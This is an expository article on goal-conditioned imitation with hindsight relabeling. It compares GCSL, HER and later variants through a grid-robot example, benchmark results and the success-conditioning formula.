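# Goal-conditioned imitation with hindsight relabeling, and when it amounts to competent goal pursuit

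## Goal-reaching policies, imitation, and what counts as pursuing a goal

Goal-conditioned imitation with hindsight relabeling trains an agent, such as a robot or a simulated character, to reach the goals it is given by copying recorded behavior. The agent acts for a while and ends up somewhere, often not where its operator sent it. *Hindsight relabeling* then replaces the *commanded goal* in the record, the one the agent received when it acted, with an *achieved goal*, an outcome it actually reached. For example, if the agent was sent to the kitchen but ended up in the hall, the relabeled record is a sound example of how to get to the hall. A model trained on many such examples learns to predict the recorded action, given the situation and the relabeled goal.

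The methods come out of reinforcement learning, which Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) describe as the study of an agent that has to learn how to behave by trial and error. They regard the field as a class of problems rather than a set of techniques, so supervised learning can be a solution, though an unusual one. Supervised learning fits a model to examples of inputs and correct outputs. Someone ordinarily has to supply the correct outputs, but relabeling gets them from the agent's own failed attempts.

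### A robot on a grid

Take a floor of 25 squares, five by five, with a robot on one of them. Number the columns from west to east and the rows from south to north, so that (1,1) is the southwest corner. The robot's *state* is the square it stands on. It has four *actions*, a move north, south, east or west, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state for each state and action. On a dry floor every move works, and the robot has *deterministic dynamics*: the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. On a wet floor the wheels spin one time in five and the robot stays put. (Real experiments can be harsher. Kaelbling, in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, tested her algorithms on a grid where a move landed on the intended square with probability 0.2 and on each neighbor of that square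 with probability 0.2 as well.)

A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from one run. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. A *goal-conditioned policy* also takes a goal as input, and sometimes the *horizon*, which is the number of steps left to reach the goal. It is usually written π(a | s, g, h), the probability of action a in state s with goal g and horizon h. On the grid, a goal is a square.

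Success can be defined in more than one way. Kaelbling's algorithms minimize the expected number of steps to the goal. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) counts a goal as achieved if the agent is there when the episode ends, so reaching it sooner earns no extra credit, and a safe detour is better than a risky shortcut. The grid examples use the second definition.

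The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it. With a reward of 1 for finishing on the goal square and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of success. A *Q-value* is the expected future reward after a given action in a given state, assuming here that the robot acts as well as possible afterwards. Suppose the robot is at (1,1) on the wet floor, with (3,1) as the goal and three steps left. The Q-value of going east is 0.896, because the robot needs two successful moves in three attempts, and if it arrives early it can stay on the goal by driving south into the wall. The Q-value of going north is 0.128, because if that move works, the robot can no longer arrive in time. It can succeed only if the wheels spin on the first move and the next two moves both work.

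### Copying actions and learning values

*Behavior cloning* is supervised learning that predicts the recorded action from the recorded state. Training maximizes the average of log π(a | s) over the data, and with enough data and a flexible enough model, the best fit matches the recorded action frequencies. If the robot went east on 60 of its 100 visits to a square, the cloned policy goes east there 60% of the time. Cloning therefore reproduces the *behavior policy*, meaning the policy or mixture of policies that produced the data, whether or not it was good. A well-known weakness is that a small error can take the robot to a square that rarely appears in the data, where the predictions are worse and another error is more likely.

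The goal-conditioned version changes only the inputs. The model now predicts the action a_t from the state s_t together with a state the same trajectory reached h steps later:

maximize the average of log π(a_t | s_t, g = s_{t+h}, h)

This is *outcome-conditioned imitation*. *All You Need Is Supervised Learning* (2022) points out that a closely related method becomes ordinary behavior cloning when the command is left out of the input. Any goal-reaching ability the policy has beyond the behavior policy must therefore come from conditioning on the command.

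Reinforcement learning with a value function works differently. It estimates Q-values and then picks the action with the highest one. The usual way to get the estimates is *temporal-difference learning*, which passes value back from one step to the one before. On the wet floor, suppose the robot already has good estimates for two steps left: from (2,1) it can reach (3,1) with probability 0.96, from (1,1) with probability 0.64. The value of going east from (1,1) with three steps left then follows from these. The move works with probability 0.8 and fails with probability 0.2, so the value is 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.896, the same figure as before. A real learner doesn't know the 0.8 and the 0.2. After each move it shifts its estimate for the square it has left a little toward the estimate for the square it has reached. In Q-learning, the standard algorithm of this kind, the update is

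Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′))

where r is the reward, s′ the next state, α a learning rate and γ a discount factor, usually just under 1, that makes distant rewards count for less. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′.

The two approaches differ because only Q-learning takes that maximum. It values the next square by the best action available there, even if the recorded robot usually did something foolish on it. Cloning estimates how often an action occurs in the record and never compares the action with its alternatives.

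Errors can compound in this comparison because each estimate depends on other estimates. Ghosh and colleagues used a value-based baseline that maintained a policy, a value function and a second "target" copy of each, while their own imitation method maintained only a policy. They also found that the imitation method's final performance varied less than the baseline's across nine settings of network size and update frequency.

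### From moving goals to relabeled imitation

Learning about one goal while heading for another is an old idea. Kaelbling's *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993) presented an algorithm for goals that change while the agent is learning. It estimates the number of steps from every state to every goal, and because the goal doesn't affect where a move leads, a single move can update the estimates for all goals at once. She reported that it needed a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning did. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced the table of estimates with a neural network that takes both a state and a goal, so that what it learns about one goal can carry over to similar ones. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) trained such networks on relabeled transitions; the method, known as HER, is still value learning.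 The imitation methods arrived together in 2019. *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (Lynch, Khansari and colleagues, 2019) trained a policy to imitate a person's free play with a simulated robot arm, taking the last state of each random excerpt as its goal. *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning* (Ding, Phielipp and colleagues, 2019) relabeled expert demonstrations with states visited along the way, then combined imitation with a value-based learner to outperform the expert. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned upside-down reinforcement learning into a practical algorithm, which trains a policy to follow commands such as achieving a certain total reward within a certain time. Goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), introduced by Ghosh and colleagues, needs no human demonstrations, because the agent repeatedly relabels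 and imitates its own trajectories. These methods differ partly in presentation. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022) treats GCSL as the special case of upside-down reinforcement learning in which the horizon is fixed.

### Pursuit or replay

If the robot wanders the dry floor at random, then over 1,600 recorded visits to the center square, (3,3), it leaves in each direction about 400 times. A policy cloned from this record without a goal input also wanders. After about 100 of the visits, the robot is on (5,3) two steps later, and every one of those trips began with a move east, because no other first move gets there in time. A model with the inputs g = (5,3) and h = 2 will therefore learn to go east with certainty, and to go east again from (4,3) with one step left. The resulting policy makes the trip every time, although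 the robot it imitates made it only one time in sixteen.

The model was trained only to predict recorded actions, and nothing in the training favored reaching the goal. Giving it g at test time amounts to conditioning on the robot reaching g, so the model predicts the action that usually accompanies that outcome. The puzzle is why this often gets the robot to g.

GCSL also works beyond toy grids. Ghosh and colleagues ran it on five simulated tasks: navigating through four rooms, pushing an object, landing a spacecraft, opening a door and manipulating an object with a robotic claw. The agent acted at random for its first 10,000 steps, then collected data with its own policy. It generally did as well as or better than both HER with a modern value learner and PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy directly from reward, though PPO did slightly better on the door task. In *RvS*, Emmons,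 Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) used plain outcome-conditioned imitation to train a two-layer network on fixed datasets. It was competitive with the far more elaborate methods of the time in every suite of tasks they considered. They also found such methods comparatively weak on random data, so the result at (3,3) should be extrapolated with caution.

The results from play data are also impressive, but they bear less on the puzzle. Lynch and colleagues trained a single policy that succeeded 85.5% of the time over 18 manipulation tasks, against an average of 70.3% for 18 specialist policies, each cloned from expert demonstrations of one task. Their policy had an extra component for choosing among different ways of reaching the same goal. More importantly, the researchers describe the person at the controls as pursuing goals throughout, so the model had competent goal pursuit to copy, whereas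 GCSL started from random behavior.

One reading is that the policy pursues goals. The other is that it replays whatever the recorded agent did on the occasions that turned out a certain way, and any success is a property of those occasions. Both readings predict the same move at (3,3), so an example like that can't show which is right. Their predictions can differ when the outcome depended partly on luck, or when the record holds no occasion of the right kind.

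### Four tests

*Competent goal pursuit* will mean something an observer can check from the outside: reaching commanded goals reliably, changing behavior with the goal, recovering from disturbances, and coping with new pairs of state and goal. (Whether a policy that does all this is an agent in any richer sense is a separate matter.)

A policy's reliability should be judged against both random actions and the best possible policy. On the wet floor, from (1,1) to (3,1) in three steps, random actions succeed 5.6% of the time and the best possible policy succeeds 89.6% of the time. A policy that succeeds half the time has clearly learned something but still pursues that goal poorly. The choice of measure also matters. Ding and colleagues sampled goals evenly from those the robot could possibly reach and counted arrivals within a small tolerance, which is close to what the test requires. Ghosh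 and colleagues mainly reported the distance to the goal at the last step, and a robot that always stops one square short scores quite well on that measure.

A high success rate can also come from a policy that ignores its goal. If the recorded robot nearly always drove to the northeast corner, a clone of it will do very well on the command (5,5). We can test for this by changing only the goal while keeping the state and horizon fixed. At (3,3) with two steps left, the goals (5,3), (1,3), (3,5) and (3,1) each require a different first move, and a policy that is sensitive to the goal will make all four. Upside-down reinforcement learning allows a similar test because its commands can specify a low return. According to *All You Need Is Supervised Learning*, the trained agents can obtain low, medium or high returns depending on the command, which a policy that only repeats its most successful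 habit could not do.

To test recovery, we can lift the robot in the middle of a trip and set it down a few squares away, with enough steps left to arrive. A memorized list of moves fails at once, but a policy that takes the current square as input at every step may well succeed without great insight, as long as the record contains trips to g from the square where the robot landed. The evidence from play fits this account. When Lynch and colleagues shifted the robot's gripper by up to 0.4 meters before a run, success fell quickly for the policies cloned from expert demonstrations and more slowly for those trained on play, which the researchers attributed to the wider range of situations in the play data. They also describe a run in which the policy failed twice to close a sliding door and succeeded on the third attempt. They offer this apparent persistence only as qualitative evidence, and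 they note that people at play drop things and pick them up again, so the record itself contains recoveries to imitate.

The remaining test uses new pairs of state and goal, and replay should fail it. The state and the goal should each be familiar, but no recorded trajectory should lead from one to the other. Suppose the record holds many trips within the three western columns and many within the three eastern ones, but none from the first column to the fifth. If the robot starts at (1,3) and is commanded to reach (5,3), it has no past success to copy, so a policy that arrives has either joined parts of different trips or generalized from similar pairs. The tester has to create this gap in the record deliberately, because the grid has only 600 pairs of distinct squares. After enough wandering, a lookup table would contain them all and could pass the other tests without generalizing. A real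 robot's positions vary continuously, so nearly every pair is literally new, and what matters is how far it is from the recorded ones. Lynch and colleagues expected their policies to generalize only to pairs "close" to those seen in training.

Value functions have generalized further than that at least once. Schaul and colleagues trained a network on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, and the actions it recommended also led to goals in the fourth room. But its training targets were the true values, and its training data included the squares of the fourth room as starting points, though never as goals. A policy that learns by imitation is given only actions and where they led, without true values or any other measure of how good each action was.

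## Relabeling achieved outcomes as goals, with and without a value function

Hindsight experience replay (HER) and goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL) both start from a recorded trajectory that ended somewhere other than the commanded goal. HER recomputes the rewards along the trajectory and uses them to update a value function, while GCSL only imitates the actions. Both learn how to get to where the agent ended up, but only HER also learns something about the goal the agent missed.

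### When nearly every attempt fails

Suppose the robot has eight steps to get from (1,1) to (5,5) on the dry floor. It must make exactly four moves east and four north, so a robot that moves at random succeeds about once in 936 trips. Suppose also that each step earns a reward of −1, or 0 if it ends on the goal. Every failed trip then earns eight rewards of −1, whether the robot finished next to the goal or spent the whole time driving into a wall. Q-learning therefore has almost nothing to learn from, which is known as the *sparse reward* problem.

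One remedy is *reward shaping*, which rewards the agent for getting closer to the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues wanted to avoid it because designing a good shaped reward requires detailed knowledge of the task. They mention a brick-stacking robot whose designers had to balance five fairly complicated reward terms. Their toy problem is a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, the goal is a random pattern, and the agent gets n flips to produce it. With 40 bits there are over a trillion patterns, and they argue that with more than 40 bits, a standard learner will never receive any reward except −1. Methods that encourage exploration wouldn't help much either, because the agent already visits many different patterns and there are too many to cover.

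### How HER uses a failed trip

HER works with any *off-policy* learner, meaning one that can learn from actions that a different policy chose. It also needs a test for whether a state satisfies a goal, and a way to find a goal that any given state satisfies. Finding such a goal is trivial on the grid, because goals are squares and we can use the one the robot is standing on.

An episode starts with a commanded goal g, and the agent follows its current policy with some randomness added. After the episode, HER computes the reward for each transition under g and stores the transition, labeled with g, in a collection of past experience (the *replay buffer*). For each transition, it also picks one or more additional goals g′ and stores a copy labeled with each g′ and the reward the transition would have earned under it. Training applies the ordinary Q-learning update to random batches from the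 buffer, with the goal as an extra input.

Relabeling is possible because the goal influenced which action the agent chose, but had no influence on where the action led. (When moves have random outcomes, choosing goals by what happened to be reached does bias the values.)

Suppose the robot starts at (1,1) with three steps and the commanded goal (4,1). It goes east to (2,1), north to (2,2) and east to (3,2). The simplest version of HER stores each of the three transitions twice, once with the commanded goal (4,1), which gives rewards of −1, −1 and −1, and once with (3,2), where the robot ended up, which gives −1, −1 and 0. The 0 marks a success that the value function can learn from, and later updates spread its effect back to the earlier squares.

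The copies labeled (4,1) are useful too, at least after other trips have produced decent estimates for that goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues used γ = 0.98 in their robot experiments. With that value, and with the trip ending on arrival, going east from (2,1) has a Q-value of −1 because it leaves the robot one step from (4,1). Going north, as the robot did, leaves it three steps away and has a Q-value of −1 − 0.98 − 0.96 = −2.94. So the failed trip helps estimate how bad it is to go north from (2,1) when the goal is (4,1).

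There are several ways to choose the additional goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four strategies:

- *final* uses the last state of the trajectory
- *future* uses k random states that the agent reached later in the same trajectory than the transition in question
- *episode* uses k random states from anywhere in the same trajectory, so it can pick a square that the robot has already left
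- *random* uses k random states from the whole of training so far

With *final* and *future*, the goals start out easy, because an unskilled agent doesn't get far, and become harder as the policy improves. The researchers call this an implicit curriculum.

### Bits and robot arms

On the bit-flipping task, the plain learner was DQN, a version of Q-learning that stores its estimates in a neural network. It solved the task only up to 13 bits, but with HER it easily solved it up to 50 bits, or about a quadrillion patterns. The 13-bit limit probably depends a good deal on the implementation. In a separate comparison in *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017), plain DQN learned nothing even with 8 bits, while DQN with HER learned with 8 and 16.

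The harder tests used a simulated robot arm with seven joints. In the *pushing* task, the arm moved a box to a target on the table. In *sliding*, it hit a puck so that it would stop at a target beyond the arm's reach, and in *pick-and-place*, it lifted a box to a target in the air. The learner was rewarded only when the object was within a fixed distance of the target. Episodes lasted 50 steps and counted as successes if the object finished within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for sliding. The learning algorithm was DDPG, which is related to DQN but handles continuous actions. It uses one network to propose an action and another to estimate that action's Q-value.

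DDPG alone solved none of the three tasks. With a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, it made some progress on sliding and none on the other two. Andrychowicz and colleagues report that DDPG with HER solved all three almost perfectly, averaged over five random seeds. Training took two and a half hours on eight processor cores for pushing and for pick-and-place, and six hours for sliding.

The researchers couldn't train any policy for pick-and-place until they started half of the episodes from a recorded state in which the gripper already held the box. They later found this unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table. The difficulty makes sense, because relabeling only produces goals that the arm has reached, so an arm that never lifts the box has no examples of a box in the air.

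The choice of strategy mattered most for sliding, which only *future* solved almost perfectly. Every strategy except *random* did well on the other two tasks. *Future* worked best with k = 4 or 8. Performance fell above 8, which the researchers attribute to too little of the buffer having the commanded goals. At k = 8 the relabeled copies already outnumber the originals eight to one, so HER works with fairly few originals, but it seems to need some.

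More surprisingly, when they replaced the sparse reward with several shaped rewards based on the distance between the object and the target, DDPG failed on every task, with or without HER. They suggest two reasons. The shaped reward differs from the actual criterion of success, and it punishes early clumsy contact, so the agent can learn to leave the box alone, as some agents did. The sparse reward could be exploited too. In the pushing task, an agent learned to press the box into the table so that the simulator's contact forces popped it out onto the target, and the researchers had to add a penalty. The value learner found this trick without any demonstration of it, because the trick scored well.

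HER also helped when every episode had the same commanded goal. Learning was faster with varied goals, however, so training on many goals should be better even when only one matters.

Finally, the researchers moved the pick-and-place policy to a physical robot, where it succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it with random errors of about 1 cm added to its observations, it succeeded in all five. In each trial, a camera and a separate network estimated the box's position only at the start. The policy then ran in a simulation set up from that estimate, and the real arm followed the simulated arm's joint angles. The trials show that the movements work on real hardware, but they can't show recovery from disturbances, because the policy would have received no new information if someone had moved the box halfway through.

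### GCSL: command, act, relabel, imitate

GCSL does without the reward and the value function. Ghosh and colleagues define its objective as the probability of being at the commanded goal at the last step, averaged over the goals that an operator might command:

J(π) = E_{g∼p(g)} [ P(s_T = g) when π acts with goal g ]

Here p(g) is the distribution of commanded goals and T is the length of an episode. The algorithm repeatedly draws a goal from p(g), runs the current policy for T steps with that goal, relabels the resulting trajectory, and fits the policy by maximum likelihood to all the relabeled data collected so far, including data from much worse earlier policies. The training examples are the same tuples (s_t, a_t, g = s_{t+h}, h) used in outcome-conditioned imitation.

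The trip from (1,1) to (3,2) has four states, so there are six ways to pair an earlier state with a later one:

| State | Action to imitate | Relabeled goal | Steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | east | (2,1) | 1 |
| (1,1) | east | (2,2) | 2 |
| (1,1) | east | (3,2) | 3 |
| (2,1) | north | (2,2) | 1 |
| (2,1) | north | (3,2) | 2 |
| (2,2) | east | (3,2) | 1 |

On a dry floor, the action in each of the six tuples is a good one for reaching that tuple's goal. The commanded goal (4,1) appears in none of them. It affected the data only by influencing what the robot did, and training doesn't use it. A trajectory of n states yields n(n − 1)/2 tuples, so one with 50 steps and 51 states yields 1,275. The software stores whole trajectories and draws random pairs of states from them during training instead of writing out every tuple.

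The relabeled actions are good examples partly because the objective depends only on the last step. Suppose the robot at (1,1) drives west into the wall and then east. One of the resulting tuples labels west as the action to take from (1,1) to reach (2,1) in two steps. This is fine if the robot has to be on (2,1) after exactly two steps, because it has one to spare, but it would be a bad action if the robot had to get there as soon as possible. The number of steps left is therefore an important input. Without it, the model is trained on both "east" and "west" for the same state and goal.

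The main description of GCSL gives the policy the number of steps left, but the default implementation that Ghosh and colleagues describe omits it, which did less harm than one might expect. Including it sped up learning on the spacecraft-landing task but worsened results on the pushing task, apparently because the policy then explored less effectively. The trained policies also took fairly direct routes, even though the objective does not reward speed. The researchers guess that this is because a network that shares its parameters across horizons tends to behave consistently over time.

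They also offer a theoretical reason why this kind of self-imitation should improve the policy:

J(π) ≥ J_GCSL(π) − 4T(T − 1)α² + C

J_GCSL is the imitation objective, the average log-probability of the recorded actions given the goals that the agent reached. α is the largest total variation distance (which runs from 0 to 1), over all states, goals and horizons, between the action probabilities of the new policy and those of the policy that collected the data. C doesn't depend on the new policy. If the new policy stays close to the old one, raising J_GCSL raises a lower bound on the true objective.

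The lower bound can be very low. With T = 50, the factor 4T(T − 1) is 9,800, so a change of 0.01 in the action probabilities lowers the bound by 0.98, while J lies between 0 and 1. We can use the theorem to decide which way to change the policy, but it gives us very little information about how often the policy will reach its goals. The proof starts from the trajectories that reached their commanded goals and then adds the relabeled failures. Log-probabilities are never positive, so the added terms can only lower the total, and the result is still a lower bound. The bound becomes tighter as the policy misses its goals less often, or as the trajectories that miss become more like those that reach them. Ghosh and colleagues also give a stronger guarantee, but it requires deterministic dynamics.

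### The benchmark results

Ghosh and colleagues ran GCSL with five random seeds on their five simulated tasks, using 50-step episodes. They compared it with TD3-HER, which combines HER with an improved version of DDPG, and with PPO, which can't use relabeled data because it learns only from its current policy's actions. GCSL beat both by a large margin on pushing and on turning a valve with the robotic claw, and by a small margin on landing the spacecraft. PPO narrowly beat GCSL on opening the door. The researchers note that exploration is less of a challenge in that task, so relabeling helped less. A variant of TD3-HER that chose from a fixed set of movements, as GCSL does, matched GCSL on the door task but did no better than the original TD3-HER on the others.

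The comparison between TD3-HER and GCSL is slightly mismatched because TD3-HER's reward favored reaching the goal quickly, while the main score was the distance from the goal at the last step, which is closer to GCSL's objective. The researchers also report the share of trials that ended within 0.1 m of the goal, which they consider a sound measure for every task except the claw.

GCSL's results varied less than TD3-HER's across nine configurations, which combined three network widths (250, 500 and 1,000 units) with one, two or four training updates per step. GCSL also has fewer hyperparameters to get wrong, since it has no discount factor or value network.

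The test with demonstrations may best show how imitation benefits from its simplicity. The researchers trained an expert on the pushing task with a shaped reward and recorded 200 of its trajectories, each to a different goal. For GCSL, they added these to the dataset at the start. For TD3-HER, they had to clone the expert, collect 200 more trajectories at random, and estimate the clone's value function from all 400 before starting reinforcement learning. GCSL improved faster than it had from scratch. TD3-HER barely improved on the cloned policy, and the researchers suspect that its value estimates were unstable and too optimistic.

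Two ablations show how much GCSL relies on reusing data. When it kept only the most recent 10,000 transitions, it still learned, but more slowly. When it relabeled only pairs of states at most three steps apart, performance dropped. On the grid, such a policy would see many examples of going one square east and none of crossing the floor. (Training on a fixed set of random data was much slower too.)

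In a smaller comparison, GCSL learned to move a robot arm's gripper to a target faster than hindsight policy gradients did, and got closer to the target. Hindsight policy gradients use relabeled data in policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO. They weight the data to correct for the agent having pursued a different goal, and the weights can vary wildly. The method needed over a million samples to run reliably on the gripper task, which is very easy. On the bit-flipping tasks in *Hindsight policy gradients*, however, it matched DQN with HER at 8 bits and slightly outperformed it at 16.

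### What happens to the missed goal

HER keeps a transition's next state, its commanded goal and the rewards under each goal, and it needs a reward function that can score any transition against any goal. GCSL keeps only the state, the action and a later state. It treats every trajectory as a successful example of reaching the goal the agent reached. If a robot sets out for (4,1) a thousand times and ends up at (3,2) each time, GCSL gets a thousand examples of how to reach (3,2) and no record that the robot was trying to reach (4,1).

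GCSL often recovers anyway, though nothing guarantees it. A network trained on trips to nearby squares may generalize to (4,1), and a policy that gets close will sometimes arrive by accident, which gives it a correct example to copy. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that GCSL's exploration is limited and relies mainly on randomness in the policy. In their implementation, however, the agent always took the most probable action after an initial random phase, so any later variety had to come from new goals, new starting points and changes in the policy itself.

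HER's extra information can also be wrong. The entry for going north from (2,1) toward (4,1) is only as accurate as the estimate for (2,2), which depends on other estimates. If those are wrong, HER can learn the wrong thing from a failure, while GCSL learns nothing from it.

### Adding negative feedback to GCSL

In *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) try to give GCSL the missing signal without a reward function. Their method, GCSL with negative feedback (GCSL-NF), trains a network to estimate the probability that each action will lead to the goal, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Training uses each trajectory twice. For a relabeled goal, it pushes the estimate for the recorded action toward 1, while a weaker term pushes the estimates for all actions toward 0. For the commanded goal, it pushes the estimate for the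 recorded action toward a number between 0 and 1 that measures how close the final state was to that goal.

That number comes from a second network, trained on the same trajectories to classify whether two states are near each other. Pairs of states up to five steps apart in a trajectory are labeled "near", and pairs further apart or from different trajectories are labeled "far". Two points on either side of a wall can therefore count as far apart even if the straight-line distance between them is short.

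The researchers tested the method on five tasks with a small set of discrete actions, using five seeds. The scores are final distances to the goal in each task's own units, so lower is better:

| Task | GCSL | HER with DQN | GCSL-NF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open plane | 0.187 | 0.066 | 0.085 |
| Plane with an obstacle | 0.341 | 0.299 | 0.152 |
| Four rooms | 0.781 | 0.658 | 0.495 |
| Navigation by laser range sensor | 0.435 | 0.734 | 0.344 |
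| Pushing a puck | 0.306 | 0.463 | 0.078 |

GCSL-NF improves on GCSL on some tasks, but it isn't reliable on all of them. In the four-rooms environment, which is 2.4 units wide, its average run ended about a fifth of the map's width from the goal. On continuous-control tasks, GCSL-NF ended closer to the target than GCSL when pushing an object (0.049 against 0.165), but plain GCSL was the best method at moving the gripper to a target (0.013 against 0.036 for GCSL-NF), a task where little can go wrong.

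Two further experiments investigate the cause. The first used the plane with an obstacle and no initial random trajectories. A version that used only relabeled goals got stuck, one that used only negative feedback improved slowly, and the full method beat both. In the second, Zhang and colleagues deliberately spoiled a policy by training it for ten updates to go right whatever the goal. GCSL never recovered, because its trips to the right became examples of how to reach goals on the right, which kept it going right. GCSL-NF recovered to nearly its usual performance.

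DQN with HER failed that test too, although it does keep the commanded goals. I'd put little weight on this as evidence against HER.

The baseline's reward was the distance to the goal. HER had failed with this kind of shaped reward on every robot-arm task in the original experiments. The baseline also took a random action only once in a thousand steps, compared with one in five in the original experiments. HER with DDPG also failed to learn pushing here, although Andrychowicz and colleagues had solved a very similar task almost perfectly with the same combination. The comparison with GCSL is more informative because the two methods share most of their components.

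Negative feedback is also cruder than a Q-value. On the trip toward (4,1), the robot's first move east was right and its second move north was wrong. If the second network rates (3,2) as far from (4,1), both moves get the same low target, though the later one carries slightly more weight. HER can assign them different values because it values each move by the square it led to. Under GCSL-NF, only other trips can offset the low target for the move east. Zhang and colleagues recognize that the signal also doesn't distinguish failures caused by a bad action from those caused by a disturbance, a faulty motor or an impossible goal.

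### Adding imitation to HER

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GCHR*, approach the problem from the other side. Their method, goal-conditioned hindsight regularization, keeps HER's value function and adds two terms to the training of the policy:

maximize Q(s, a, g) + α log π(a_t | s_t, g′) − β KL(prior ‖ π)

The first term is the usual one, which favors actions with high Q-values. The second is GCSL's imitation of recorded actions under relabeled goals. The third keeps the policy close to a *prior*, a mixture of the actions that a slightly older copy of the policy would take to reach the goals visited on the same trajectory. (KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are.) The weights α and β were 1 and 0.2 by default.

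The prior uses visited goals as possible stepping stones. If the agent can get from s to g′ and from g′ to g, then an action that heads for g′ is worth considering when the goal is g. This gives the policy actions to try even when no trajectory has gone from s to g. But the prior doesn't depend on whether a visited goal lies in a useful direction. At (2,1), with (4,1) as the commanded goal, the visited squares are (1,1), (2,1), (2,2) and (3,2), and heading for them mostly means going west or north. Only the Q-value favors going east, so the policy still needs the value function to choose the direction.

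Lei and colleagues prove that the prior gets better at reaching goals by way of intermediate ones as training continues. The proof assumes that the policy is already improving for every state and goal, and that all states satisfying a goal are about equally good starting points for reaching other goals. Both assumptions are strong, and the first is close to what one would want to prove.

The experiments covered eight simulated tasks, four with a robot arm and four with a robotic hand, each with five seeds. The method did better on all eight than every competitor, including HER, GCSL and several weighted forms of imitation. In one comparison it succeeded on 60.5% of pushing trials, against 10.2% for HER with DDPG, and on 75.5% of trials in which the hand's fingers had to reach set positions, against 23.4%. The pushing figures probably come from early in training, because the same method reached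 99.5% on that task after training in another experiment. If so, they reflect faster learning rather than a large difference in final ability. The method also needed less data, though the difference was smaller. To reach 45% success at pushing, HER needed over 6,000 training samples and the new method about 4,000. On the hardest tasks, in which the hand had to rotate a block about several axes, success rates were lower and varied more between runs.

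When the researchers removed each addition in turn on the four arm tasks, they found that the prior over visited goals contributed more than the imitation of recorded actions. Most of the improvement over HER therefore came from actions that the policy proposed for other goals and that a value function evaluated.

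## What policy results from imitating successes

GCSL has no value function to compare east with north, yet its policy often picks the right one. To see why, suppose the imitation is perfect, with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to match the action frequencies in the data exactly. The policy then has an exact formula.

### Old habits, reweighted

The model predicts which action the recorded robot took in state s, given that it went on to reach g. Write β(a | s) for the behavior policy, and count the number of steps left as part of the state. Let Q(s, a, g) be the probability that the robot reaches g if it takes action a in s and then carries on as it did in the data. Bayes' rule gives

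π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) Q(s, a, g) / V(s, g)

where V(s, g) is the probability that the recorded robot reaches g from s, whatever it does first. V is the same for every action, so π(a | s, g) is proportional to β(a | s) Q(s, a, g). Both Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, and Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, build their analyses on this formula. The policy keeps the old habits but reweights them by how often each action led to g.

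Unlike the Q-values in Q-learning, these assume that the robot goes back to its old ways after the first move.

The formula explains why imitating the wandering robot at (3,3) gave a policy that always reaches (5,3) in two steps. There β is 1/4 for every action, Q is 1/4 for east and zero for the other moves, and V is 1/16. The new probability of going east is therefore (1/4 × 1/4) / (1/16) = 1. Reweighting alone gives the same policy as choosing the best action when every other action has a Q-value of zero.

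On the wet floor the other actions don't drop out. Suppose the robot has three steps to get from (1,1) to (3,1), and the record again comes from random wandering:

| First move | Share in the record | Chance of reaching (3,1) afterwards | Share after conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 25% | 13.6% | 60.7% |
| North | 25% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| West | 25% | 4.0% | 17.9% |
| South | 25% | 4.0% | 17.9% |

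Going east is best, but a robot following the conditioned policy drives into a wall more than a third of the time, because the recorded robot sometimes did that and still arrived. If the robot uses the conditioned policy for all three steps, it succeeds about 64% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random wandering and 89.6% for the best possible policy. Training on more of the same random wandering wouldn't close the gap to the best policy, since these figures already assume unlimited data.

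The recorded behavior affects the conditioned policy most when the best action is rare. Suppose one route always works, but the recorded robot took it only 1% of the time and otherwise took a route that works half the time. The conditioned policy takes the reliable route only 2% of the time and succeeds 51% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the recorded robot.

### The optimization problem behind the formula

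Russo fixes a single criterion of success, such as reaching one particular goal, and asks what optimization problem the formula solves. It turns out to be a *trust-region* problem. Trust-region methods, a family that includes PPO, look for an improved policy within a limited distance of the old one, because estimates based on the old behavior become unreliable once the agent starts visiting different states. Success conditioning exactly solves

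maximize Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(a | s) A(s, a)

subject to Σ_s d⁺(s) χ²(s) ≤ Σ_s d⁺(s) I(s)

Here d(s) is the expected number of visits to s per recorded trip, and d⁺(s) is the same number for successful trips only. The *advantage* of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it is than the recorded average. The distance between the policies is the chi-squared divergence, χ²(s) = Σ_a (π(a | s) − β(a | s))² / β(a | s). The *action-influence* I(s) is the standard deviation of the Q-values over the recorded actions divided by their mean, all squared. It is large when the choice of action strongly affects the chance of success.

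In PPO and its relatives, the researcher chooses how far the policy may move. Here the data determine the limit, and the policy always moves exactly that far. Russo proves that the following quantities are equal at every state:

- the relative improvement, meaning the average advantage of the new policy's actions divided by V
- the size of the policy change, χ²
- the action-influence, I

The proof starts by rearranging the Bayes formula to get π/β − 1 = A/V. This means an action's probability rises by the same percentage by which its value exceeds the average. All three quantities then equal the average of (A/V)² over the recorded actions.

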